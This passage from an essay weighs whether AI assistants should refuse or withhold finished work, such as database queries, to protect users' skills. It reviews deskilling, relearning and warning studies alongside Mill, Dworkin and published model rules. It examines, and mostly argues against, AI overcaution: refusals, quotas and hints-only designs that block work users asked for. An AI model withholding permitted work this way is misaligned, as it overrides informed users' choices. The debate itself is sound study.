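None of the studies tested people who understood the risk to their skills and then decided how to use AI. Liu and colleagues' participants didn't know they would lose the assistant, and the Turkish pupils didn't notice that they were learning less. The programmers did know that a quiz was coming, and about half of those with the assistant used it in ways associated with higher scores. An informed analyst might do the same, or might decide that the skill isn't worth the effort. In a survey of American health workers described in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of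 nurses were already worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

The most likely harm to an informed adult is probably that she learns fewer new techniques and works less carefully or patiently without help. That could matter a good deal at work, but it isn't far-reaching in Dworkin's sense. The experiments also tested people on the kind of task they had just done with AI, so they don't show that relying on AI for queries would weaken the analyst's judgement about anything else. A large loss over several years remains possible, but nobody has tested for one, so the possibility doesn't meet Dworkin's burden of proof.

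### The experiment that would settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work one period with AI and one without, in random order. This would remove much of the doubt caused by changes in the patients, but it would be less suited to measuring skill decay, because a doctor who lost skill in the first period would carry the loss into the second. Liu and colleagues want experiments that follow people over many sessions, which is closer to what is needed for the analyst's case.

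A long trial could measure both lost skill and lost autonomy by randomly assigning analysts to receive finished queries or write their own. It would need a third group that received finished queries but regularly saw its own test results, so that its members knew what they were losing. A two-year trial that began with 1,200 analysts who could all write queries would have 400 in each group, enough to detect a difference as small as the one in the second fractions experiment (d = 0.2).

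Every three months, all three groups would take a test without AI. Some questions would use familiar techniques, with plenty of time and payment for each correct answer. A growing gap between the groups on these questions would show skill decay. Similar questions with flat pay and a skip button would show whether people had started trying less hard. Questions on a technique introduced after the study began would show what people had failed to learn.

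Few employers would ban a useful tool for two years, and some people would use it secretly despite a ban. A more practical experiment would give teams the assistant at different, randomly chosen times and compare those who had it with those still waiting, though the comparison would end once the last team got it.

The most important result would be the third group's score on the familiar, paid questions. If it stayed within a few points of the score of the people who wrote their own queries, withholding answers would prevent little skill loss among informed adults. If it fell by half, the analyst's total loss of skill would look like a realistic danger, and how quickly she could recover it would matter much more.

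## Whether lost skills can be recovered

If the analyst could regain her skill by practicing in the evenings for a few weeks, even losing it completely would only be a nuisance. Mill, Dworkin and Feinberg all care whether a loss is irreversible, so they would find it much harder to justify protecting her from one she can repair.

People may lack a skill when they want it for several reasons. The analyst may only need practice. A hiker who always navigates by phone could also relearn to read a map, but not in the hour after his battery dies on a mountain. The new graduate on the analyst's team has nothing to recover, because he never learned to write queries. Her colleague who gives up after two minutes could regain almost any skill with practice, but he may have lost the patience for it.

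### How fast unused skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve some physical movement. It estimates that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months when researchers measured accuracy, 13 months when they measured speed, and 11 months when they measured a mixture.

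If accuracy kept falling at the same rate, the gains from training would be gone after 13 months. The analyst's total loss after a year is therefore more plausible than it would seem from the AI studies alone. But writing a query involves little movement, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which records to combine. She had also used the skill at work, and people who have practised a skill for years may keep more of it than people who have just finished training.

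Pilots seem to keep some parts of their skill much better than others. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) summarises research by Casner and Schooler in which airline pilots who relied on automation kept their motor skills but got worse at the thinking that flying requires. The paper reports that between 38% and 44% of pilots who flew by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight failed basic tests of situational awareness in a simulator. Similarly, the analyst might still remember how to lay out a query but not notice that it leaves out returned goods.

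People's resuscitation technique usually gets noticeably worse within three to six months of a course, although many certificates last two years. A rescuer could probably relearn the technique in an afternoon, but not in time to help someone whose heart has already stopped.

### How much faster people relearn

Failing a test after a long break doesn't show that a skill has gone for good. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and timed how long he took to learn them again. He called the reduction "savings":

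savings = (original learning time − relearning time) ÷ original learning time

When Hermann Ebbinghaus relearned lists of nonsense syllables after a day, he saved about a third of the original learning time, and after a month he still saved about a fifth. Nonsense syllables are unusually hard to remember, so people would probably retain more of a skill they had understood and used at work. If an analyst first needed 100 hours to learn to write queries and could now relearn the skill in 30, she would save 70% of the original time.

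Relearning also makes decay hard to measure. In *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), 150 people learned four tasks, including two air traffic control simulations, and returned a month later. The results show that the way researchers measure and analyse performance can bias estimates of decay, especially when people are relearning. For example, if people improve during a long test, their average score will hide how badly they started. The hiker on the mountain needs to know how well he would do on his first attempt, but the analyst can judge her loss by how well she does after a week of practice.

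Office workers have lost skills to older software too. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that didn't use AI. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They are probably the closest real counterparts to the analyst. Their forgetting makes it more plausible that she could forget a great deal, but someone can forget a task completely and still relearn it within a week.

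### What happens after access to AI ends

Researchers have hardly measured whether people recover skills they lost because of AI. To do so, they would have to show that people got worse while using AI, take the AI away, and then follow those people until they recovered or stopped improving. Nobody seems to have published a study that does all of this.

*AI as Teammate* describes lost skills as the simplest harm to treat in principle, because trainees can return to the practice that AI displaced. But the physician Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo there is “no established solution against deskilling right now”. Both may be right, since practice is the obvious remedy but nobody has properly tested it.

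The Norwegian study comes closest to testing whether lost skills can be recovered, because Pedersen and colleagues kept following doctors after they stopped using the software. The researchers found no clear loss of skill. Of the six experienced doctors, three found polyps less often than before and three more often, roughly what chance would produce. However, they did not test the doctors without the software during the months the doctors used it, so the doctors may have lost some skill and recovered it, or never lost any.

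*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) examines the ability to tell true information from false, which matters more for self-government. Over four weeks, participants judged items before, during and after help from an AI. Their unaided accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points per step when tested just after the AI's help, but by only 3.5 points when tested before it. The paper attributes the steeper fall at least partly to short-term dependence or tiredness. If that is right, people partly recovered before their next session. The smaller fall is harder to dismiss, because any tiredness from the previous session should have passed.

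Some people who use AI lose no skills, so they have nothing to recover. In the experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants worked on a problem and then answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse on these questions, and the less educated among them did modestly better. The paper treats this as short-run performance, not evidence of lasting skill.

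### Skills people never learned

Someone who never learned a skill has no earlier learning to shorten the time they need. If learning to write queries takes 100 hours, a graduate who never learned will need all 100, while an analyst who once knew how needs 30.

*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025) reports one of the few experiments that tested for this kind of loss after a long delay. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 Brazilian business students to prepare a short presentation about artificial intelligence with ChatGPT or without any AI. He gave them a surprise test 45 days later, which 85 took. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. The ChatGPT group also reported studying less, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap from 11 percentage points to 6.5.

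Barcaui concludes that the students who used ChatGPT forgot faster, but his data can't show this, because he didn't test what either group knew when they finished studying. He starts both groups' forgetting curves at 100%. If the ChatGPT group had known 72% of the answers at the start and the other group 86%, and both had then forgotten a fifth of what they knew, their scores after 45 days would have been almost exactly the ones he found. He also gave nobody a chance to relearn the material, so the experiment shows a gap that lasted for weeks without further study, but not how long it would take to close with study.

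Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and allowed some to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students allowed to use AI for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could be due to chance.

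Study time may explain much of the disagreement. The two groups of American students worked for about the same time, whereas Barcaui's ChatGPT users studied for little more than half as long as their classmates. How students used AI probably mattered too. Most of the Americans who used it asked it to explain things. The 9% who mainly had it do the work handed in better essays than students without AI, but did no better when they wrote unaided a week later. These students chose how to use it, so they may have differed in other ways.

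On a much larger scale, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* compares word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they can't. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on the word problems fell by 25% relative to the graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. A 25% fall in the odds would, for example, lower the share of students answering correctly from 70% to about 64%. The students can still learn the material later, but American colleges use these tests to decide who may start algebra courses that count towards a degree, so a gap could delay them.

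Some of these gaps seem to reflect slower learning rather than a failure to learn. In the logic-puzzle study by Wu and colleagues, people who had requested AI help earlier averaged 3.42 correct items a minute after it was removed, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. This 11% difference may partly reflect existing differences between people who chose to request help and those who didn't, and more practice might well close it.

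### Losing the patience to practise

If using AI made people permanently less patient, they might never recover the other skills they had lost. The main evidence that AI use reduces patience comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested people only within a single session.

A longer experiment gives some reason for optimism. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Two weeks after the experiment ended, those who had taken the longer break felt more competent and more autonomous than the others, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. They also said they were using AI less, although the usage records some of them shared showed no clear difference. Only 442 people answered the final survey. The researchers also didn't test skills, so these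 people may have felt more competent without being more skilled.

Park and colleagues make the strongest claim that dependence on AI can become practically irreversible. Their mathematical model tracks a person's skill, H, and the share of work she delegates, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill changes at this rate:

α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The term before the minus sign represents learning, which requires practice and some existing skill. The term after it, βHD, represents forgetting, which speeds up as the person delegates more. The constants α and β set how fast people learn and forget. Park and colleagues conclude that once skill is close to zero, learning is so slow that even removing the AI would not restore the skill.

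This conclusion assumes that people with little skill learn very slowly, which ignores the savings that make relearning faster. The equation also does not fully support it. If the analyst stops delegating altogether, D is zero and she stops forgetting. Her skill then returns slowly at first but speeds up as she improves. She would need 6.7/α units of time to get from no skill to 90%, about three times the 2.2/α she would need if she started at 50%. Skill stays near zero in the model mainly because people go on delegating.

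As preliminary support, Park and colleagues say that the Turkish pupils who had a hint-giving tutor recovered fully, but those pupils had shown no loss of skill.

### Ten minutes a day or thirty hours later

Even when a skill can be recovered, keeping it might take less time than relearning it. Suppose, though, that a try-first rule takes the analyst ten minutes a day, or about 42 hours over a year of 250 working days. If she could relearn queries in 30 hours, she would save time by letting the skill go and relearning it later, even if she were certain to need it. The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are invented, and the second-to-last column includes any expected harm.

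| Assumption | Hours spent keeping the skill | Hours lost by letting it go | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will certainly need the skill after a year | 42 | 30 | Relearn it |
| A draft takes 5 minutes, not 10 | 21 | 30 | Keep it |
| Relearning takes 60 hours | 42 | 60 | Keep it |
| She has a one-in-four chance of needing it | 42 | 7.5 | Relearn it |
| She won't need it for five years | 208 | 30 | Relearn it |
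| She needs it suddenly, and the delay costs her the equivalent of 40 hours' work | 42 | 70 | Keep it |
| There is a 10% chance that a mistake she can't spot costs her 200 hours' work | 42 | 50 | Keep it |

With the other figures unchanged, regular practice takes less time than relearning only if relearning takes more than 42 hours or a draft takes less than about seven minutes. If she waits five years, relearning takes far less time, because she would have to practise every year but relearn only once. Even if she had forgotten everything and needed the full 100 hours, relearning would still take less time.

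The comparison assumes that ten minutes a day would preserve her skill, which favors the rule and which nobody has shown. It also counts all ten minutes as lost time, which is a little unfair to the rule because a good draft gets some of the day's work done.

When keeping the skill would take less time than relearning it, the analyst has a good reason to practise. That isn't enough reason for anyone to make her practise, because she may value an hour today more than an hour next year. She can't weigh the risk of missing a mistake if she doesn't know about that risk, but a warning would inform her.

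### Which losses come near the threshold

If the analyst can relearn how to write queries in weeks or even a few months, her own loss is far from what Mill, Dworkin or Feinberg had in mind. She gives up some convenience and perhaps some money, and she can reverse her decision whenever she wants the skill enough to practise.

An emergency can make a recoverable skill matter much more, because the harm may be permanent even if the loss of skill is not. The hiker could die on the mountain because he can no longer read the map he is carrying. His case comes close to the threshold for refusal if he often walks alone in remote places, but falls well short of it if he keeps to busy paths. In an emergency, the analyst might miss a deadline or, at worst, lose her job. Rules that require pilots and rescuers to practise their skills are mostly there to protect other people, so they aren't paternalistic.

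Failing to learn a skill comes closest to the threshold when the learner is a child, whose future Feinberg wanted adults to keep open. An adult such as the graduate can usually still learn the skill, though it will take the full effort of learning it from scratch. A child who leaves school unable to write or reason with numbers may also be able to catch up, but by then he may have missed courses and jobs that won't be available later.

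A lasting loss of patience would be the most serious possibility for adults. But someone who won't practise may simply have better things to do. He has lost part of his capacity for self-government only if he wants to practise and can no longer keep at it, and no study has yet shown that AI causes this loss.

Researchers could investigate both kinds of recovery by adding a final stage to a long trial of AI assistance. They would take the assistant away, pay people to practise, and record how many hours each person needed to regain their old score. A group of beginners would practise alongside them for comparison. If former experts needed 30 hours and beginners 100, the loss would be limited to the time spent relearning. If the experts needed as long as the beginners, the loss would be as bad as never having learned. If many experts still hadn't regained their old scores after 200 hours, the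 loss would start to look irreversible.

To measure patience, the researchers could give the same people difficult problems on unrelated subjects a day, a month and six months after they lost the assistant, and pay them for correct answers. If people who had used AI gave up sooner than those who hadn't on the first day but not after a month, their impatience would be temporary. If they still gave up sooner after six months, even on problems they wanted to solve, that would be the best evidence so far for the argument from future autonomy.

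## Whether milder measures would do, and who should decide

Suppose researchers found that people who rely on AI for years lose a skill they can never fully recover. If a warning would protect them as well as a refusal, Dworkin's principle of the least restrictive alternative would still rule out refusing them. Anyone who defends refusing the analyst has to show that gentler measures would fail and say who may make that judgement about her.

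### Warnings about a person's own use

The best evidence on warnings comes from Maier and colleagues. In August 2026, they had 704 people in the UK practise fractions and then take a six-question test without AI. Most practised with an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if explicitly asked. After each exercise, about half of these people read a short message about their use of the assistant.

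People who read these messages asked for the full answer on about one exercise in nine, compared with one in six for those who didn't. They then got about 66% of the test questions right, and the others got about 60%. Both differences only narrowly passed the researchers' planned statistical tests. The true effect on test scores could range from nothing to a doubling of the odds of a correct answer.

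The messages did little to stop people asking for a first answer. About 38% of those who received only the messages requested at least one, much the same as in the group with the plain assistant. But after taking one answer, people took the next one too 56% of the time with the messages, compared with 70% without. This is encouraging for the analyst, whose problem is a long run of requests.

Maier and colleagues also tried rewards. Some people earned ten points for a correct answer if they had requested only guidance, but one point if they had requested the full answer. They used the assistant less but did no better on the test. Wu and colleagues found that people made more requests when there was less to deter them. A small deterrent can evidently change how often people ask for help, but that alone may not improve their skill. This is a concern for any plan to slow the analyst down with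 delays.

The test came straight after the practice, and the researchers had told everyone to expect it. The analyst has no test coming, so she may care less about the content of a message. Warnings can also fail to influence the people who need them most. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, cites research on warning labels for sugary drinks. The labels had little effect on people with poor self-control and more on people without that problem, who disliked the labels. We would expect this from Arneson's argument about good and poor choosers. Maier and colleagues found no sign that their messages worked less well for people who lacked confidence or disliked hard thinking, though the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

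They would not apply all their advice to the analyst, either. They recommend that an assistant offer learners guidance first and give the complete solution on request. But they accept that a complete answer directly serves someone who wants to get a task done, such as sorting data.

### Explanations and a chance to try first

An answer with an explanation still gives the analyst what she asked for, but she may not read the explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A page on how the query works would therefore probably do little to reduce her over-reliance, but one line saying that the total leaves out returned goods might reduce it a lot, because she could check that against the invoices in a minute.

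In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", which includes making people commit to their own answer before they see an AI's advice. *AI Watchdog* reports that such measures have reduced uncritical acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. It also reports that three forcing measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and that they worked worst for people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

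These experiments tested whether people accept bad advice, not whether they keep a skill. Newer experiments don't settle the question of skill either. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, people with the Guided Hints design did much better (by 1.14 standard deviations) on a problem-solving task than those with an ordinary assistant, but they seem to have had the assistant's help during the task. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) looked at forcing measures in AI-assisted writing and asked people how these had affected their critical thinking. Their answers are weak evidence of what they could later write alone.

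If the analyst can skip the attempt, she may always do so, though many students with a similar option did not. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, gave 885 programming students a chatbot that offered only hints unless they pressed a button marked "See Solution". Their teachers had told them they were welcome to press it. Half pressed it on none of the three problems, and 14% pressed it on all three. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey with a similar split, in which 54% of science and engineering students used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut.

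The students who always pressed the button averaged 66 in their supervised exams, and those who never pressed it averaged 73. One week's exercise can hardly have caused that gap, since the exams covered the whole course. The button probably attracted students who were already struggling, and time pressure was one of the main reasons students gave for using it. A supporter of firmer measures could argue that a skippable prompt fails these students. That would justify a prompt they couldn't skip only if they benefited from it, and Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can demotivate weaker learners and make them rely on the system more.

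### Regular practice without the assistant

The assistant could also answer the analyst's requests from Monday to Thursday and suggest on Fridays that she write a query alone. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating assisted and unaided work in this way, but as a proposal that still needs testing. Brief unaided practice may not be enough, since many of the airline pilots who flew by hand for a few minutes on each flight still failed tests of situational awareness. If the analyst spends her Fridays typing familiar commands, she may not get any better at noticing a missing category of sales.

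*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes an alternative to full help or none for physical tasks such as performance driving. The assistance guides the user towards situations she can learn from while keeping her performance high. For queries, an assistant might write the routine parts and leave the analyst to decide which records to count. She would still finish by noon and would practise the judgement she most needs.

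### Withholding that the user cannot skip

The main evidence for firmly withholding answers is still the hints-only tutor in the Turkish school, whose users did about as well on the exam as pupils with textbooks. In the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who received only the messages scored 67%, and those who practised without any AI scored 65%. Under both measures, people did about as well as they would have without AI, but the messages required no refusals. On those figures, refusing would have prevented no further loss.

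That comparison slightly overstates how well the messages worked, because the group with the plain assistant scored 62%, which may not have been a real loss. Maier and colleagues think this is partly because their assistant never volunteered a full answer. Fewer than 40% of the people with the plain version asked for one. For many users, it may be enough for assistants to stop providing finished work that nobody requested, but that wouldn't be enough for the analyst, who requests it every day.

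Firm withholding is also hard to enforce. According to *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), students can get round a tutor's guidance by rephrasing the request or asking more directly. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, reports that instructions alone do not reliably stop a capable model from giving in to a frustrated student. Pisan's tutor therefore uses a separate program that sets, on an eight-step scale, how much help each reply may contain, a filter that removes solution code, and a second model that checks risky replies. This design shows how a company could enforce a refusal, but Pisan tuned it on scripted students, so it does not show whether real people would benefit from one.

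### Where people go when an assistant refuses

In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 132 students on a beginners' programming course one of four assistants, none of which would supply a full solution. Twenty students (15%) said they had also used another chatbot. The share was highest, at 23%, among students whose assistant could see their code but replied only with questions. It was 9% to 15% in the other groups, though the difference could be due to chance. Most of those who used another chatbot complained that they hadn't received enough guidance.

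The figure for office workers would probably be higher. The researchers had told the students to use the course's assistant, and excluded anyone who never did from the analysis. Hints were also enough for 128 of the 132 students to solve all three problems. An analyst with a report due at noon has more reason to leave the assistant, and has no teacher who might notice.

Most students still stayed, so a refusal does not always send people to a competitor. Some of those who stayed spent more time getting help. Students whose assistant asked questions but could not see their code sent it about eleven messages per problem, compared with four or five in the other groups. People may also stay and reword the request. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who asked ChatGPT why it was qualified for a job and was told that it had no qualifications. He got a usable answer by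 asking how he should answer the question himself, but other students did not try again.

### Mill on who judges best

If refusal did work better than anything milder, somebody would still have to decide when to use it. Mill thought outsiders would usually decide badly, and Dworkin sets out his reasons. Even an ordinary person knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, and she cares far more about how her life goes. Society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong, and it may well misapply even the right ones to individuals. Mill concluded that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, “the odds are that it interferes wrongly and in the wrong place”.

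The judge James Fitzjames Stephen, a contemporary of Mill's, replied that nobody had proved that adults know their own interests well and pursue them steadily. He suggested that many may not, and that they would benefit from some compulsion. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later complained that Mill gave the average person the psychology of a middle-aged man, with settled desires that outside influences rarely disturb. Hart's point applies well to products designed to be pleasant and quick to use.

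These replies show that people sometimes judge badly. Mill's argument needs only the weaker claim that outsiders usually judge worse, so an assistant would have to judge better than the analyst to defeat it. Dworkin adds that an argument about who is likely to judge better depends on the evidence, which is why he thinks Mill also relied on a second argument. On that argument, coercing someone for her own good denies her status as an independent agent, and better data about the analyst would not change that.

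An assistant has some advantages over the officials Mill had in mind. It may have a record of every query she has requested, and research on thousands of other users might let it estimate her risk of losing the skill better than she can. But the record doesn't contain her reasons. She may be leaving for a law degree in September, or practising with a colleague at lunch. The assistant can tell her everything it knows in two sentences, and she would then have its facts as well as her own, so its knowledge is a much better reason to inform her than to overrule her.

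Mill's claim that other people care less about the analyst's interests than she does is even more plausible of a company. *Brainrot* points out that developers have no clear incentive to encourage people to use their products less, and that the usage limits on free plans exist for financial reasons. A company could also profit from withholding answers, by selling hints on its cheap plan and answers on its expensive one. Denton and colleagues describe how the companies behind recommendation systems moved from counting clicks to pursuing users' "long-term value", and then mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back. A company that refused the analyst's request for the sake of her future might measure its success the same way.

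### Quotas, chosen guidance and steering at scale

Current writers disagree about how far assistants should go. *Brainrot*, from May 2026, argues that hard measures are "most likely necessary". It first proposes that assistants ask users more questions, and illustrates this with three simple conversations in which the model was told to balance the request against "protecting the user's cognitive abilities". It then considers assistants that notice over-reliance and suggest a break, but predicts that people will ignore these suggestions, as many ignore the warnings on tobacco and alcohol.

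The paper's hard measures are quotas that shut the assistant down after a certain amount of use, and it defends them mainly as a remedy for addiction. An addict who wants to stop and can't is a good candidate for Feinberg's soft paternalism. The analyst shows no sign of addiction, and a quota would suit her badly because it would cut her off after a fixed number of requests, perhaps halfway through a report, whether or not she was learning from them.

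Laukkonen and colleagues, also writing in May 2026, care more about who sets an AI system's goals, and they want users and communities to keep that power. One person could choose a system that just follows instructions, and another could choose one that supports her long-term development. This would suit the analyst, who could pick either. But users and communities may disagree, and the paper's general principle doesn't settle who should then prevail. If the analyst's profession decided that every analyst must be able to write queries, it is unclear whether that would count as a community choosing for itself or as other people choosing for her.

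Koralus objects to the steering itself. An assistant that takes part in most of a person's decisions can nudge her in all of them, and Koralus warns that at this scale gentle paternalism could become a kind of "soft totalitarianism". Part of the objection is about accountability. Everyone can see and argue about a warning on a cigarette packet, but if an assistant warns the analyst and not her colleague, they have no common policy to argue about. Tailoring refusals to each person's history would make them more accurate, but also harder for the public to check.

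Koralus also argues that central steering stops people from learning by trial and error. Default pension plans, for example, may serve savers well today but leave them less able to cope when conditions change. Suppose every leading assistant made analysts keep practising writing queries, and within five years nobody needed to write one. Millions of people would have wasted time because of the same wrong guess. If analysts decide for themselves, some will keep the skill and others will drop it, and everyone can see how each group fares.

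One could reply that assistants steer people whatever they do. Cass Sunstein argues this about choices in general, since somebody has to pick a default. Koralus answers that many of the settings in which people choose developed without a designer, as old cities did. This answer is less convincing for assistants, because a company designs them, and its decision to supply finished code at once also affects what millions of people learn. But withholding the query still differs from supplying it, because it serves an aim that somebody else has chosen for the analyst instead of the one she stated.

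### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

The companies' published rules are closer to Mill's position than to that of *Brainrot*. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the assistant may voice a concern if it thinks a user's plan goes against her real interests, but it must then respect her wishes unless another rule forbids it. Mill set the same limit. The assistant might tell the analyst that she is losing a skill, but it would still give her the query.

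Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude also says Claude should respect choices it would not make itself. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only her, Claude should generally favour her autonomy. The constitution's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection, which is closer to Dworkin's hypothetical consent than to Mill. The test is also compatible with soft paternalism, because Claude can most easily find out what the analyst thinks on reflection by asking her.

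Neither document supports hard paternalism towards her, though each company can rewrite its own rules.

### A trial of refusal against milder measures

Nobody seems to have compared firm withholding with all these alternatives over a long period. A trial could take 2,400 analysts who can already write queries and randomly assign 400 to each version of the assistant.

| Version | What happens when the analyst requests a query |
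|---|---|
| Answer only | She gets the query |
| Warning | She gets the query, and a weekly note about her own use |
| Explanation | She gets the query, with a line on what it leaves out and how to check it |
| Try first | She sees a box for her own draft and a button that skips it |
| Weekly practice | She gets the query, but on Fridays the assistant suggests that she write one alone |
| Hints only | She gets hints and can't unlock the query |

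After a year, everyone would write queries and look for errors in the assistant's work without using AI, and would be paid for correct answers. The researchers would count each person in her original group even if she had switched to another tool. Otherwise the hints-only version might look good only because the people it annoyed had left. They would also record missed deadlines and hours worked, since preserving a skill by making people work late has a downside.

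The important comparison is between hints only and the best of the milder measures. The researchers should name the measure they expect to do best in advance, because the top result among four versions will be partly due to luck. The warning is the obvious candidate. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.14 standard deviations. If the hints-only group finished no more than 0.05 ahead, the trial would practically rule out an advantage of 0.2, the size of the gap in the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues. Refusal would then add too little to justify the extra burden on the user. If the hints-only group finished half a standard deviation ahead and most of its members had stayed, the milder measures would not be an adequate substitute.

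The trial would make refusal look better than it would in ordinary use, because everyone in it would have agreed beforehand that the assistant might refuse them. The researchers should therefore treat the share of people who switched to another tool as a minimum for ordinary use.
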